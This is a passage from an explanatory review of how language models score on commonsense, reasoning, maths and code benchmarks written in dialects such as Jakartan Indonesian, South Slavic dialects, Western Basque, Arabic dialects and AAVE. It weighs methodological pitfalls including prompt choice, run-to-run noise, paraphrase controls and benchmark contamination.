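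The first comparison scores the two dialects on different sets of questions. The row for standard English covers 11,672 MMLU questions, while the row for Chicano English covers only the 6,772 that Multi-VALUE altered. GPT-4o-mini scored 71.5% in the first row and 65.4% in the second, which the paper reports as a drop of 6.1 points. But a table in its appendix gives 4,506 correct answers for the Chicano subset, which fits the paper's other figures only if it counts correct answers to the standard-English versions of those 6,772 questions. GPT-4o-mini's standard-English score on the same questions was therefore 66.5%, and the gap is about 1.1 points. The other five points arise because the questions that Multi-VALUE could alter were harder even in standard English.

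The correction moves Chicano English from the dialect with GPT-4o-mini's largest accuracy drop on MMLU to the one with its smallest. Another appendix table supports this, because it includes every question in both rows and shows a drop of just 0.7 points. The Singaporean figures hardly change, since Multi-VALUE altered nearly all the questions for that dialect.

### Floors, ceilings and prompts

A model that scores near chance looks robust because its accuracy has little room to fall. Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model that Tran and colleagues tested, scored 33.0% in standard Vietnamese and in all six dialects on the VialectBench task of judging whether one statement follows from another. A model could get about that score by choosing the same one of the three possible answers every time. This floor effect is not evidence that the model understands dialect.

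When a test is too easy, a ceiling effect can hide the accuracy gap. GPT-4o scored 94% on the multiple-choice questions in standard Vietnamese and 93% or 94% in every dialect, but the questions may have been too easy for a slight misreading to matter. Comparing error rates helps when scores are near the ceiling. On SciQ, Pan and colleagues' set of science questions, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell only 1.6 points in Singaporean English, from 97.7% to 96.1%, but its error rate rose by about 70%, from 2.3% to 3.9%.

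The prompt can also create a floor effect. Wibowo and colleagues tried eight prompt templates on each open model. With five solved examples in the prompt, BLOOMZ's gap ranged from −0.7 to 8.4 points depending on the template. The gap was less than a point in either direction on the three templates where BLOOMZ scored between 54% and 58% in standard Indonesian, and at least 6.4 points on the four where it scored above 65%.

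The published results give each model's best score on each version of the test, so a model's two scores may come from different prompts. BLOOMZ's best standard score came from a prompt that included an instruction to answer like someone who knows Jakartan culture, while its best colloquial score came from a prompt without that instruction. For Sailor-7B, a South-East Asian model, the standard score came from a prompt with five solved examples and the colloquial score from a prompt with none.

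Taking the best of several scores also lets luck inflate the result. In an extreme case, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Task, Different Statement* that GPT-4o-mini solved 43.7% of their problems in one try, but 54.8% if a problem counted as solved when any of six tries succeeded. Picking the best template for a whole test inflates scores in the same way, but much less than picking the best try for each problem. Using the template with the highest standard score for both versions makes the gap too large, because some of that score is luck that the colloquial version won't share. It is safer to choose the template on separate questions and then use it for both versions.

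Scoring rules can matter as much as prompts. In a small experiment on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Singh changed only the rule that extracts the final answer from a model's text, and measured accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. If colloquial questions lead a model to phrase its answers more casually, a strict extraction rule could produce a gap by itself. The gap can also depend on how refusals are scored. GPT-4 refused to answer 15 standard and 11 colloquial COPAL-ID items, and Wibowo and colleagues counted these as wrong. If those refusals come from the same runs as the published scores, leaving them out would raise GPT-4's gap from 1.1 to about 1.8 points.

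### Would the answers have changed anyway?

The same model can answer the same question differently on a second try. Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, measured this as a control in HIVE, a set of tools that imitate typed and spoken input. They gave five open models identical questions twice, and 7.5% of the answers flipped between right and wrong. The models always chose the most likely next token, so random sampling did not cause the flips. The hardware adds numbers in a varying order, which slightly changes the rounding. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the answer then differs.

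On 559 items, 7.5% would be about 42 flips, more than twice the 20 invented for GPT-4 above. About half would look harmful, even though the wording hadn't changed. Such flips go both ways about equally, so they hardly affect the average gap, but any count of harmful flips should be reported with the re-run figure. Re-runs should matter less for tests that compare the probabilities of fixed answer options, as Wibowo and colleagues did with their open models, because the model doesn't write a long answer that can vary between runs.

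Averaging several runs of each question removes much of this noise. In Wang's HumanEval example, it lowers the smallest difference a paired comparison can detect from about 8 points to between 2 and 4.

The noise also makes it hard to show that a model has no gap. A non-significant McNemar test may only mean that the test was too small. To show that a gap is smaller than some margin m, Singh uses a standard formula for the number of questions needed:

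n = p × (2.49 / m)²

Here p is the share of answers that flip. The formula assumes that the true gap is zero and gives the test an 80% chance of confirming it. With p at 7.5% and a margin of two points, n is about 1,160, twice the size of COPAL-ID. If dialect causes more flips, n has to be larger.

### Would any rewording have done the same?

To show that a drop is larger than paraphrasing alone would cause, researchers need a second rewording that stays in the standard language.

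Zhang and colleagues rewrote mathematics, logic and programming problems in standard English, for example by spelling out subgoals or removing the story, and checked that the answers stayed the same. In one experiment, GPT-4o chose which problems to rewrite and how, without information on which rewrites had worked before. On the 208 of 1,064 problems it rewrote, the average accuracy of eight models fell by 5.6 points, with losses from 0.5 points for Qwen3-Plus to 15.4 for GPT-5-mini. When GPT-4o also had a guide based on earlier results, accuracy on the problems it rewrote rose by 11.0 points. Rewording can therefore change accuracy in either direction by more than the 2.8-point average gap on VialectBench. However, these rewrites reorganise the whole problem, unlike most colloquial variants.

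Lighter paraphrasing usually has smaller effects. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), Gemma 3 12B scored 56.7% on original MMLU questions and 55.5% or 54.3% on paraphrases, depending on how tightly the researchers controlled the rewording. But *Position* (2025) reports shifts of up to 15 points in either direction for seven small models, even after averaging 20 answers per question.

Ideally, the people who write the colloquial version would also write the standard-language control, changing about as many words. Researchers could then compare the two rewordings with McNemar's test. If a language model writes the control instead, the human-written colloquial version may seem to lower accuracy more than it does. *Brittlebench* (2026) suggests that paraphrases written by models can make questions easier, either because they make the language more uniform or because models do better on text that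 models wrote.

Few dialect studies have these controls. Neither Pan and colleagues nor Wibowo and colleagues report a re-run or a reworded standard version. VialectBench happens to include something close to such a version, since its Northern variants are in the dialect nearest to standard Vietnamese. Models scored 0.4 points higher on these variants than on the originals, so rewriting alone did not lower their scores. But the Northern rewrites probably changed less of the text than the others, so they are a weak control for the dialects around Hue.

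Hu and colleagues control for both rewording and lost meaning. On GSM8K, a tidy rewording in standard English lowered their models' accuracy by 6.6 points, slightly more than the 5.7 points for a casual spoken version. A language model judged that 17% of the tidy versions and 11% of the casual ones no longer asked the same question, so part of each drop comes from lost meaning. Casual language therefore doesn't explain the whole 5.7-point drop.

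### Has the model seen the standard version before?

Benchmarks like COPA and GSM8K have been public for years, and developers train models on large amounts of web text. If that text includes the test questions, the benchmark is contaminated, and a model may have memorized the answer to the standard version but have to work out the answer to the variant. Part of the accuracy gap would then come from memorization, and rewording the question in standard language would also produce that part.

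The same drop in accuracy can therefore support two different conclusions. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, paraphrased school science questions, saw the accuracy of two 7-billion-parameter models fall, and took this as a sign of memorisation or brittleness. If the questions were rewritten in dialect, a similar fall could be mistaken for dialect bias. Comparing the dialect version with a standard-language paraphrase helps to separate the two explanations, because neither version matches the memorised text. The separation is incomplete, since a model may still recognise a familiar problem more easily in a paraphrase than in dialect.

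Testing on new questions is a stronger check for memorisation. Hu and colleagues repeated their GSM8K test on GSM1k, a set of newly written problems in the same style. Accuracy fell by an average of 9.0 points on the old problems and 7.1 on the new ones across six kinds of spoken-style rewording. Memorisation could account for the difference, which is about a fifth of the loss on GSM8K.

COPAL-ID's questions were also new when GPT-4 answered them in September 2023, so its small accuracy gap is unlikely to reflect memorised answers. But both versions of the questions are now public, and a model trained on them could answer both equally well from memory without understanding Jakartan any better.

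## Do models do worse on commonsense questions in colloquial language or dialect?

Most tested models do worse, but the strongest ones lose little or nothing. Both patterns appear in the results that Wibowo and colleagues published on COPAL-ID, the set of 559 Indonesian items, for models released up to early 2024. A negative gap means that a model scored better in Jakartan than in standard Indonesian.

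| | Standard | Jakartan | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.0% | 95.6% | −0.6 |
| GPT-4 | 92.1% | 91.1% | 1.1 |
| ChatGPT | 76.7% | 76.6% | 0.2 |
| Sailor-7B | 73.9% | 66.1% | 7.8 |
| SeaLLM-7B | 73.2% | 64.1% | 9.1 |
| BLOOMZ-7B | 66.9% | 58.7% | 8.2 |
| Bactrian-X-7B | 63.5% | 59.4% | 4.1 |
| PolyLM-13B | 63.2% | 58.5% | 4.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 58.0% | 54.3% | 3.7 |
| XLM-R Large (fine-tuned) | 64.2% | 63.0% | 1.3 |
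| IndoBERT (fine-tuned) | 61.0% | 60.6% | 0.4 |
| XLM-R Base (fine-tuned) | 56.0% | 57.4% | −1.4 |
| mBERT (fine-tuned) | 55.6% | 56.4% | −0.7 |

The drops for Sailor, SeaLLM and BLOOMZ are too large to be chance, however many individual answers flipped. For Bactrian-X, PolyLM and Llama 2, the published scores aren't enough to tell whether the differences are due to chance. The choice of prompt doesn't explain the larger drops. With five solved examples in the prompt, Sailor lost 6.6 to 12.3 points on each of the eight templates, and SeaLLM lost 4.8 to 12.5.

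The scoring method may explain part of the difference between GPT-4 and the open models. GPT-4 and ChatGPT answered with an option's number, whereas Wibowo and colleagues scored the open models by the probability of each option's text, which odd spellings can lower. Scoring probably doesn't explain the whole difference, though. SeaLLM got its best scores from a template that lists both options first. Spelling should matter less with that template because the model only has to repeat text from the prompt, but its score still fell by 9.1 points.

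### Dialects with less written text

A harder test came from a 2024 shared task, a competition in which several teams submit answers to the same questions. It used COPA items in three South Slavic dialects, with 500 test items in each: Cerkno from western Slovenia, Chakavian from the Croatian coast, and Torlak from south-eastern Serbia. Faisal and Anastasopoulos competed and listed the results, which include these:

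| Model and method | Cerkno | Chakavian | Torlak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, ten example questions | 73.4% | 89.0% | 97.4% |
| GPT-4, no examples | 66.4% | 77.4% | 89.4% |
| Aya-101, four solved examples | 69.4% | 75.6% | 84.0% |
| BERTić, fine-tuned | 57.2% | 62.6% | 72.2% |
| Mixtral, fine-tuned on the standard language | 55.6% | 60.6% | 73.8% |
| XLM-R Base, fine-tuned | 56.4% | 52.2% | 57.0% |

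Aya-101 is an open model that covers 101 languages, and BERTić is a small model trained on Bosnian, Croatian, Montenegrin and Serbian.

The competition's test items were only in dialect, so these scores don't show how much accuracy drops from standard language to dialect. For a rough comparison, Wibowo and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored 97.2% on XCOPA-ID, a translation of COPA into standard Indonesian. GPT-4's best Torlak score is about the same, while its best Cerkno score is 24 points lower.

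Faisal and Anastasopoulos report standard and dialect scores for Aya-101 on validation sets of 100 items each. It scored 76% in standard Slovenian and 62% in the Cerkno dialect, and 81% in standard Serbian and 73% in the Torlak dialect. These figures are rough because the sets are so small. The same model scored 11 points higher on the 500 Torlak test items than on the 100 validation items. Still, it probably does do worse on dialect, since Ljubešić (2024), in *DIALECT-COPA*, also found the dialect sets significantly harder than the standard ones.

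GPT-4 lost only about a point on Jakartan, even though Jakartan shares very few word sequences with standard Indonesian. A dialect's distance from the standard may therefore matter less than how much of it was in the model's training text. Jakartan is the everyday speech of a capital city and appears constantly in Indonesian media, whereas the Cerkno items come from the area around one small town, Idrija. This is only a plausible explanation, because none of these studies measured what was in the training text.

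### Solved examples and fine-tuning

ChatGPT's tiny gap on COPAL-ID depends on having seen solved examples. The prompt could also include an instruction to answer like someone who knows Jakartan culture, and the gap varied as follows:

| ChatGPT prompt | Standard | Jakartan | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 67.3% | 62.3% | 5.0 |
| No examples, cultural instruction | 69.9% | 62.8% | 7.2 |
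| Five examples | 76.7% | 74.4% | 2.3 |
| Five examples, cultural instruction | 76.7% | 76.6% | 0.2 |

The examples for the Jakartan test were also in Jakartan, so ChatGPT may have learned about the dialect, the task, or both from them. Most of the benefit was common to both versions of the test. Without the cultural instruction, the examples raised the standard score by 9.5 points and the Jakartan score by 12.2. GPT-4 scored almost the same on both versions even without examples, with a gap of 0.7 points.

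The scores without examples are more relevant to how well a chatbot serves Jakartans, because people rarely include five solved problems before a question.

Examples also seem to help with the South Slavic dialects. GPT-4 averaged 86.6% with ten example questions and 77.7% without them, although different teams ran the two versions and their prompts may have differed in other ways. Faisal and Anastasopoulos describe the examples as the first ten test questions without their answers. If so, seeing some of the dialect may help even without solved examples. Ljubešić also found that ten examples greatly improved results, most of all for the dialects with the lowest scores. *JSI and WüNLP at the DIALECT-COPA Shared Task* (Ljubešić, Kuzman and colleagues, 2024) reports that a few dialect examples did about as well as fine-tuning on hundreds of items in the standard language.

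Giving the model a dictionary had mixed results. *Incorporating Dialect Understanding Into LLM Using RAG and Prompt Engineering Techniques* (Perak, Beliga and Meštrović, 2024) combined GPT-4 with retrieval, which looks up relevant material and adds it to the prompt. The competition entry used Cerkno and Chakavian word lists and also told GPT-4 to reason and to grade its own answer. Compared with the paper's simpler prompt, it scored 4.4 points higher on Cerkno (70.8%) but 1.0 point lower on Chakavian (76.4%).

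Wibowo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning made their four smaller models "quite robust to colloquial texts". The evidence for this is weak. XLM-R Base and mBERT scored about 56% on a test where guessing would score 50%, so they had little accuracy to lose. XLM-R Large provides better evidence, because its standard score was about the same as those of PolyLM and Bactrian-X, yet it lost 1.3 points while they each lost more than 4. On 559 items, however, these are net losses of only 7, 26 and 23 correct answers. The models were also tested differently. The fine-tuned ones had learned to choose between two options, while PolyLM and Bactrian-X were scored on the probability they assigned to the text.

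In Slovenian, by contrast, the gap between standard language and dialect grew from 14 points to 21 after Faisal and Anastasopoulos fine-tuned Aya-101 on a mixture that included 400 items in the Cerkno dialect. The model's validation score rose from 62% to 70% in Cerkno and from 76% to 91% in standard Slovenian.

### Spotting an impossible story

All the tests so far require a choice between two options, but BasPhyCo, the set of 356 Basque stories, requires more. In one of its stories, translated into English, George fills a glass with water, puts it in the microwave and turns the microwave on, the water gets hot, and he adds a tea bag. In one impossible version the water gets cold, and in another George puts the glass in the microwave before he fills it.

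Bengoetxea and colleagues test the model on three levels:

1. It says whether the story is plausible.
2. If the story is impossible, it picks out the sentences that conflict.
3. It names the physical state that makes them conflict, from a list of 14 such as temperature, location and wetness. For the water that got cold, the answer is temperature.

An impossible story counts at the second level only if the model got the first level right, and at the third only if it got both earlier levels right. The two best models were Llama-3.1-70B, released by Meta in 2024, and Latxa-3.1-70B, which is Llama 3.1 with further training on Basque.

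| | Llama, standard | Llama, Western | Latxa, standard | Latxa, Western |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible or not | 84.8% | 74.2% | 81.5% | 80.3% |
| Conflicting sentences | 47.7% | 35.6% | 48.1% | 46.9% |
| Physical state | 26.8% | 17.6% | 30.5% | 28.0% |

At the first level, Llama gave 38 fewer correct answers in Western Basque than in standard Basque. That drop is too large to be chance, however many answers changed in each direction, though the 356 stories are variations on 117 originals and so aren't fully independent. Llama's score at this level was only 2.8 points lower in standard Basque than in Italian, about a quarter of the drop from standard to Western Basque.

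The lower scores at the later levels include failures carried over from the first, but Llama also did worse in Western Basque at each step. In standard Basque it recognised 200 of the 239 impossible stories and found the conflicting sentences in 57% of those. In Western Basque it recognised 172 and found the conflicting sentences in 49% of those. Once it had found the conflict, it named the right state 56% of the time in standard Basque and 49% in Western. A test of plausibility alone would have missed the drops at the later steps.

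The other six models' results are harder to interpret because all six scored below 67.1%, even in standard Basque. A program that always answered "impossible" would score 67.1%, since about two-thirds of the stories are impossible. One way to correct for this is to average a model's accuracy on possible stories with its accuracy on impossible stories, so that always giving the same answer would score 50%.

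For Google's Gemma 2 9B, the drop in Western Basque is larger after the correction. Its raw accuracy fell by only 1.4 points, from 66.0% to 64.6%, but its corrected score fell by 4.9 points, from 68.1% to 63.2%. The model was much more likely to call a story impossible in the dialect, and it was right about only 59% of the possible stories, down from 74%.

### Missing knowledge or unfamiliar wording?

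Questions about microwaves and tea bags require little knowledge of Basque customs, so missing cultural knowledge can hardly explain Llama's drop in performance. Unfamiliar wording and mistakes in the machine-written Western text are more likely causes.

Many COPAL-ID items require local knowledge, such as which rice dish people eat for breakfast, but both versions of an item require it equally. We can estimate how much lacking this knowledge lowers models' scores by comparing their results on the standard items with those on XCOPA-ID, whose questions have little to do with Indonesia.

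| | XCOPA-ID (standard) | COPAL-ID (standard) | COPAL-ID (Jakartan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97.2% | 92.1% | 91.1% |
| ChatGPT | 90.8% | 76.7% | 76.6% |
| Sailor-7B | 76.8% | 73.9% | 66.1% |
| BLOOMZ-7B | 76.2% | 66.9% | 58.7% |

ChatGPT lost 14 points when the questions required local knowledge and almost nothing when the wording became colloquial. Sailor, a model built for South-East Asia, lost 3 points on local knowledge and 8 on colloquial wording. The two problems can therefore occur separately. The local-knowledge comparison is rough, because the two sets contain different questions and the English originals of XCOPA-ID have been public since 2011.

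Knowledge and wording are harder to separate when an item depends on an idiom. In one such item, a grandfather "likes to drink water while diving", an Indonesian expression for doing two things at once, and the right answer is that he finishes his work quickly. Wibowo and colleagues found that colloquial wording lowered the prompted open models' performance most on items of this kind.

In *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues*, Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in Arabic with newer models. They built ArabCulture-Dialogue from 3,471 short conversations about daily life in 13 countries, each in both Modern Standard Arabic and the country's dialect. Native speakers revised or wrote these versions. The model picks the culturally appropriate reply from three options, so random guessing would score 33.3%. The prompt either gives no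 location or names the region and country.

| | Standard, no location | Dialect, no location | Standard, country named | Dialect, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.3% | 94.8% | 95.3% | 94.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.2% | 93.9% | 95.0% | 93.9% |
| Hala-9B | 77.9% | 73.3% | 82.0% | 76.3% |
| SILMA-9B | 78.3% | 71.6% | 78.4% | 71.4% |
| Jais-2-8B | 74.0% | 71.0% | 76.6% | 73.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 67.1% | 60.9% | 71.0% | 64.3% |
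| Fanar-1-9B | 39.1% | 35.0% | 61.8% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.4% | 35.4% | 38.0% | 36.8% |

With this many pairs, any gap above about 3.3 points is statistically significant, no matter how many answers flipped. Most of the smaller models have gaps that large, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both released in 2025, have almost none. Qwen3's zero gap without a location means little because the model scored only two points above guessing.

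Naming the country raised scores in standard Arabic relative to dialect for 11 of the 12 models tested. A likely reason is that the dialect itself reveals the country. A question about weddings is easier if the reader can tell that the speakers are Emirati, and the standard version may not show this unless the prompt names the country. GPT-5's scores on the 1,390 conversations about country-specific customs fit this explanation. Without a location, it scored 90.8% in standard Arabic and 92.4% in dialect. With the country named, the standard score rose to 92.7%, while the dialect score hardly changed, at 92.3%. The comparison with the country named is therefore the fairer measure of how the wording affects performance.

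Al Kautsar and colleagues score these country-specific conversations separately from the rest. In standard Arabic with no location, SILMA scored 71.5% on the country-specific conversations and 82.9% on the others. The dialect gap was smaller on the country-specific conversations for SILMA (5.2 points against 7.8), about the same for Gemma 2 (6.1 against 6.3), and somewhat larger for Hala (5.1 against 4.4). If dialect lowered scores mainly because models lacked local knowledge, the gap should have been much larger on the country-specific conversations. Unfamiliar wording therefore seems to lower scores by roughly the same amount whether or not the question needs knowledge of one country.

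A model can understand a dialect and still score low on questions written in it. ALLaM-7B, a model built for Arabic, was the best of the open models at translating the dialogues from dialect into standard Arabic. When no location was given, it chose the right reply only 39.8% of the time in dialect and 41.8% in standard Arabic. Its main difficulty must be something other than the dialect, perhaps its cultural knowledge or the multiple-choice format.

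### Does regional training close the gap?

Bengoetxea and colleagues attribute Latxa's small losses to its training on Basque. Latxa is Llama with extra training, so the two models are closely comparable, but the group's later paper makes clear that Latxa-70B also wrote the Western text. A model tends to generate words to which it assigns high probability, so it may handle its own text better than another model would. The invented words and grammatical mistakes in that text may also have hurt Llama's performance more than Latxa's.

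The smaller Latxa-8B did not write the text, so it offers a partial check. On the measure that averages possible and impossible stories, it fell from 69.5% to 66.7%, while Llama-3.1-8B fell from 61.9% to 57.3%. The Basque-trained model again lost less, but only by about two points, compared with almost nine for the 70B models. The two Latxa models may also write in similar ways. A Western version written by a native speaker would settle the question.

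Even if the advantage is real, it might not extend to other Basque dialects. Bengoetxea and colleagues note that Basque models tend to generate Western forms, which suggests that their training text contains a lot of Western Basque.

The Arabic results include a similar pair, Gemma 2 9B and SILMA-9B, which is Gemma with further training on Arabic. When the country was named, SILMA scored about 7 points higher than Gemma in both standard Arabic and dialect, so the gap between the two varieties was about the same for both models (7.0 points for SILMA and 6.7 for Gemma). The Indonesian results are similar. Sailor and SeaLLM beat the general open models in both varieties but scored 8 or 9 points lower in Jakartan than in standard Indonesian, about the same drop as BLOOMZ. Sailor scored about as well in Jakartan as BLOOMZ did in standard Indonesian.

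A Jakartan user is therefore still better off with Sailor than with BLOOMZ. But regional training that raises the standard and colloquial scores equally does not narrow the gap between them. The training text may be mostly in the standard language, which would teach a model more about the region than about how people there talk.

Mousi and colleagues are more optimistic about regional models. For AraDiCE, they tested models on PIQA, WinoGrande and OpenBookQA (elementary science questions that also need common sense) in standard, Levantine and Egyptian Arabic. Jais and AceGPT, both built for Arabic, generally handled all three varieties better than Llama 3 and Mistral, which also did worse on WinoGrande in dialect than in standard Arabic.

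However, Mousi and colleagues often compare dialect scores with English ones, which combines the effect of switching to Arabic with the effect of dialect. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, Llama 3 scored 85% in English, 74% in standard Arabic, 71% in Levantine and 73% in Egyptian, so most of the drop from English to dialect came from switching to Arabic.

AraDiCE's results for a later group of models also conflict with the newer evidence. The best of these models on its PIQA test was Fanar, an Arabic model built on Gemma 2 9B, which did particularly well in Egyptian. On ArabCulture-Dialogue, Fanar scored well below Gemma in both varieties and had a wider gap between them. The two tests measure different things, so both results may be right. But several of AraDiCE's creators also helped build Fanar, and the report on the model, *Fanar* (2025), uses AraDiCE's PIQA as a test. An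 evaluation by another team therefore carries more weight.

A model built for a language is not necessarily strong in it. Bengoetxea and colleagues tested eight models on the original Italian stories, and the two built for Italian did worst, behind even Latxa-8B, which was trained for Basque.

### Larger and newer models

A larger model doesn't necessarily have a smaller gap than a smaller one in the same family. Llama-3.1-8B lost 6.2 points at the first level of BasPhyCo and the 70B version lost 10.7, partly because the smaller model had less accuracy to lose. But the 70B model kept 71% of its above-chance accuracy in Western Basque, while the 8B model kept 61%. The larger model was also far more accurate in Western Basque than the smaller one was in standard Basque.

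The models with very small gaps are commercial ones whose developers don't publish their size or training data, so we can't tell from these results whether size, better data or later training explains the small gaps. The models' age alone doesn't explain them, because GPT-4 had almost no gap on Jakartan in 2023, while 9-billion-parameter models still lost 5 to 8 points on Arabic dialects in the 2026 study.

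Al Kautsar and colleagues write in their abstract that models perform worse in dialect on all of their tasks, but the two strongest models did only slightly worse on the multiple-choice questions. With the country named, GPT-5's accuracy fell by 0.5 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 1.1. Gemini's error rate rose from 5.0% to 6.1%, or about 38 more wrong answers in 3,471 conversations. A test set the size of COPAL-ID would be too small to detect such a loss.

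*Evaluating Arabic Large Language Models* (Alzubaidi, Alsuwaidi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 40 Arabic benchmarks and found only a few serious efforts to test dialect and culture. The tests behind the Arabic results are also easier than open questions would be, because the model only has to recognise a good reply. *Beyond MCQ* (Bhatti and Alam) converted multiple-choice questions about Arabic culture into open-ended ones, in standard Arabic and several dialects. Al Kautsar and colleagues cite it as finding that models did worse both on open-ended questions and in dialect.

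GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also had more trouble writing dialect than reading it. When asked to continue a conversation in a particular country's dialect, they produced text that a language-identification program matched to that dialect only 45% and 51% of the time. Some mismatches may be the program's errors, since neighbouring dialects are hard to tell apart.

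## Does the same drop appear in mathematics, logic, code and factual questions?

COPA's answer key records only which ending most people find likelier, so a model that gets an item wrong in dialect may have chosen an ending that some readers would defend. Mathematics and code leave little room for such disagreement. The answer to ReDial's fishing trip problem is 80 minutes, and a program either passes its tests or fails them. If accuracy on these tasks still falls when the wording changes, disputable answers are an unlikely reason, but the rewording may have changed the question.

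Most models do worse in dialect on these tasks too. The reported drops range from less than one point to more than 40, but the largest are weak evidence of how dialect affects performance.

### Four kinds of task in AAVE

Lin and colleagues tested 13 models on ReDial between September and December 2024. The code questions come from HumanEval and MBPP, the mathematics from GSM8K and SVAMP, the logic from LogicBench and FOLIO, and the planning questions, such as the fishing trip, from AsyncHow. These are the results when the prompt didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning:

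| | Questions | Standard, average | AAVE, average | Average gap | GPT-4o's gap | o1's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 314 | 63.2% | 56.3% | 6.9 | 2.9 | −0.6 |
| Mathematics | 300 | 76.8% | 70.6% | 6.2 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 362 | 62.2% | 56.4% | 5.8 | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Planning | 240 | 30.2% | 21.2% | 9.0 | 47.1 | 1.7 |
| All | 1,216 | 59.7% | 52.9% | 6.8 | 11.6 | 2.6 |

The headings for mathematics and logic appear to be swapped in the published tables, and the table above corrects this. o1 scored 0.878 under "Math", but no number of correct answers out of 300 mathematics questions gives that score. It does match 318 correct answers out of the 362 logic questions. The overall scores are also consistent with the category scores only if the two headings are switched.

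The overall drop was statistically significant for every model except Llama-3-8B. GPT-4o's drop was among the largest, but most of it came from planning questions. It answered 141 fewer questions correctly in AAVE, and 113 of those were planning questions, where its score fell from 78.3% to 31.2%. On the other 976 questions, its score fell by 2.9 points.

o1's smaller drop is mostly a logic problem. It gave 32 fewer correct answers in AAVE, 23 of them on logic. That loss is too large to be chance, however many individual answers flipped. Logic questions may also be the easiest to damage by rewording, since their answers can depend on a single "if" or "not".

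A few scores were higher in AAVE. Llama-3.1-70B scored 76.7% on mathematics in standard English and 89.3% in AAVE. (The published table lists this result as logic.) The gap probably reflects a problem with the standard English run rather than an advantage of AAVE, because the same model scored 88.0% in standard English and 87.0% in AAVE when asked to think step by step. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 3.5 points higher on code in AAVE than in standard English, but 3.8 points lower in AAVE when asked to think step by step in both.

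AAVE speakers wrote the ReDial variants, which then went through several rounds of checks, so the rewriting is unlikely to have damaged many questions. But Lin and colleagues did not have people solve the questions in either version, so their results don't show whether AAVE speakers would find the two versions equally easy. In COPAL-ID, people were tested on both varieties and scored the same.

### Does chain of thought help?

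GPT-4o's overall gap shrank from 11.6 to 4.3 points when it was told to think step by step. All of the narrowing was in planning, where its AAVE score rose from 31.2% to 66.2%. This may be because, without being told to, GPT-4o usually wrote out its working on the standard planning questions but often skipped it on the AAVE ones. On the other three groups, it still gave 28 fewer correct answers in AAVE.

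For GPT-4, the same chain-of-thought request widened the gap from 6.7 to 11.5 points. Its standard score rose from 67.8% to 70.6%, while its AAVE score fell from 61.2% to 59.0%. Most of the AAVE decline was in code, where the score fell from 72.3% to 60.8%. Of the 12 models tested both ways, five had a smaller gap with chain of thought and seven had a larger gap, though many of the changes were slight.

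OpenAI trained o1 to reason before it answers, and o1 had a smaller gap than every other model except Llama-3-8B. Llama-3-8B solved only 2.5% of the planning questions in standard English, so its score on them could barely fall. This suggests that training a model to reason helps more than asking it to. But o1 may differ from GPT-4o in other ways, so the comparison can't show that the reasoning training made the gap smaller.

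### Exam questions

Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, found much larger losses in AAVE on MMLU, the set of four-option exam questions. They had a language model convert 2,850 MMLU questions and 1,333 logic puzzles from the BIG-bench Hard collection into AAVE, using a prompt that covered 11 grammatical features. They asked seven models to reason through both versions.

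The paper reports average drops, relative to the standard-language score, of 15.5% in social science and 18.2% in the humanities, but the published humanities scores also give about 15.5%. In percentage points, the seven models lost an average of 11.0 in social science, 10.3 in the humanities, 7.3 in science and technology, and 3.8 on the logic puzzles. GPT-4 Turbo was the strongest model on almost every subject, yet it lost 14.2 points in social science, more than any other model except Gemma 2.

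Lee and colleagues also tested seven models on MMLU in AAVE, with a very different result. The changes in score ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 1.1. Newer models can't fully explain the difference, because GPT-4o-mini, one of the seven, scored lower than GPT-4 Turbo in standard English but lost only 1.2 points in AAVE.

The amount of rewriting is a more likely explanation. Lee and colleagues changed about two features per question and left more than a quarter of the dialect questions unchanged, while Zhou and colleagues applied a long list of features to every question. Heavier rewriting also gives the model doing it more chances to alter the meaning. When Zhou and colleagues converted the AAVE questions back into standard English, they found 93.7% semantic equivalence. If that means 6.3% of the questions no longer matched the originals in meaning, and the models could only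 guess at those, GPT-4 Turbo would lose nearly four points from this alone.

The results for Arabic are more consistent, and people made all the translations. Altakrori and colleagues tested 19 open models with up to 13 billion parameters on 3,135 MMLU questions in each variety. The models averaged:

| | Average accuracy | Gap from standard Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| English | 62.8% | −10.9 |
| Standard Arabic | 51.9% | |
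| Emirati | 49.8% | 2.1 |
| Egyptian | 48.9% | 3.0 |
| Saudi | 48.2% | 3.7 |
| Syrian | 46.6% | 5.3 |
| Moroccan | 45.0% | 6.9 |

Every model averaged lower across the five dialects than in standard Arabic. The mean gap was 4.2 points, well under half the drop from English to standard Arabic. Moroccan shares the fewest words with standard Arabic and had the largest gap. But Saudi shares the most and had only the third-smallest gap, so shared vocabulary doesn't explain the whole order.

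Native speakers checked a sample of the translated questions and found inaccuracies in about 5% of them, and the team then revised the Syrian and Emirati sets. Even if the models had to guess the answers to 5% of the dialect questions, their average score would fall by only 1.3 points.

Altakrori and colleagues also used Google Translate to turn the questions into English before the models answered. The average score rose to 57.2% for questions translated from standard Arabic and to about 53.3% for those translated from dialect. A gap of almost four points remained even though the models received only English. Either Google Translate has trouble with the dialects too, or some dialect questions had lost information before the translation into English.

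Telling the models which dialect they were reading lowered their scores by about two points on average. Gemma 3 12B lost between 5 and 16 points, depending on the dialect. Naming the country had mostly helped in Al Kautsar and colleagues' test of Arabic conversations, but those questions required knowing the country, which an anatomy question does not.

### The largest reported drop

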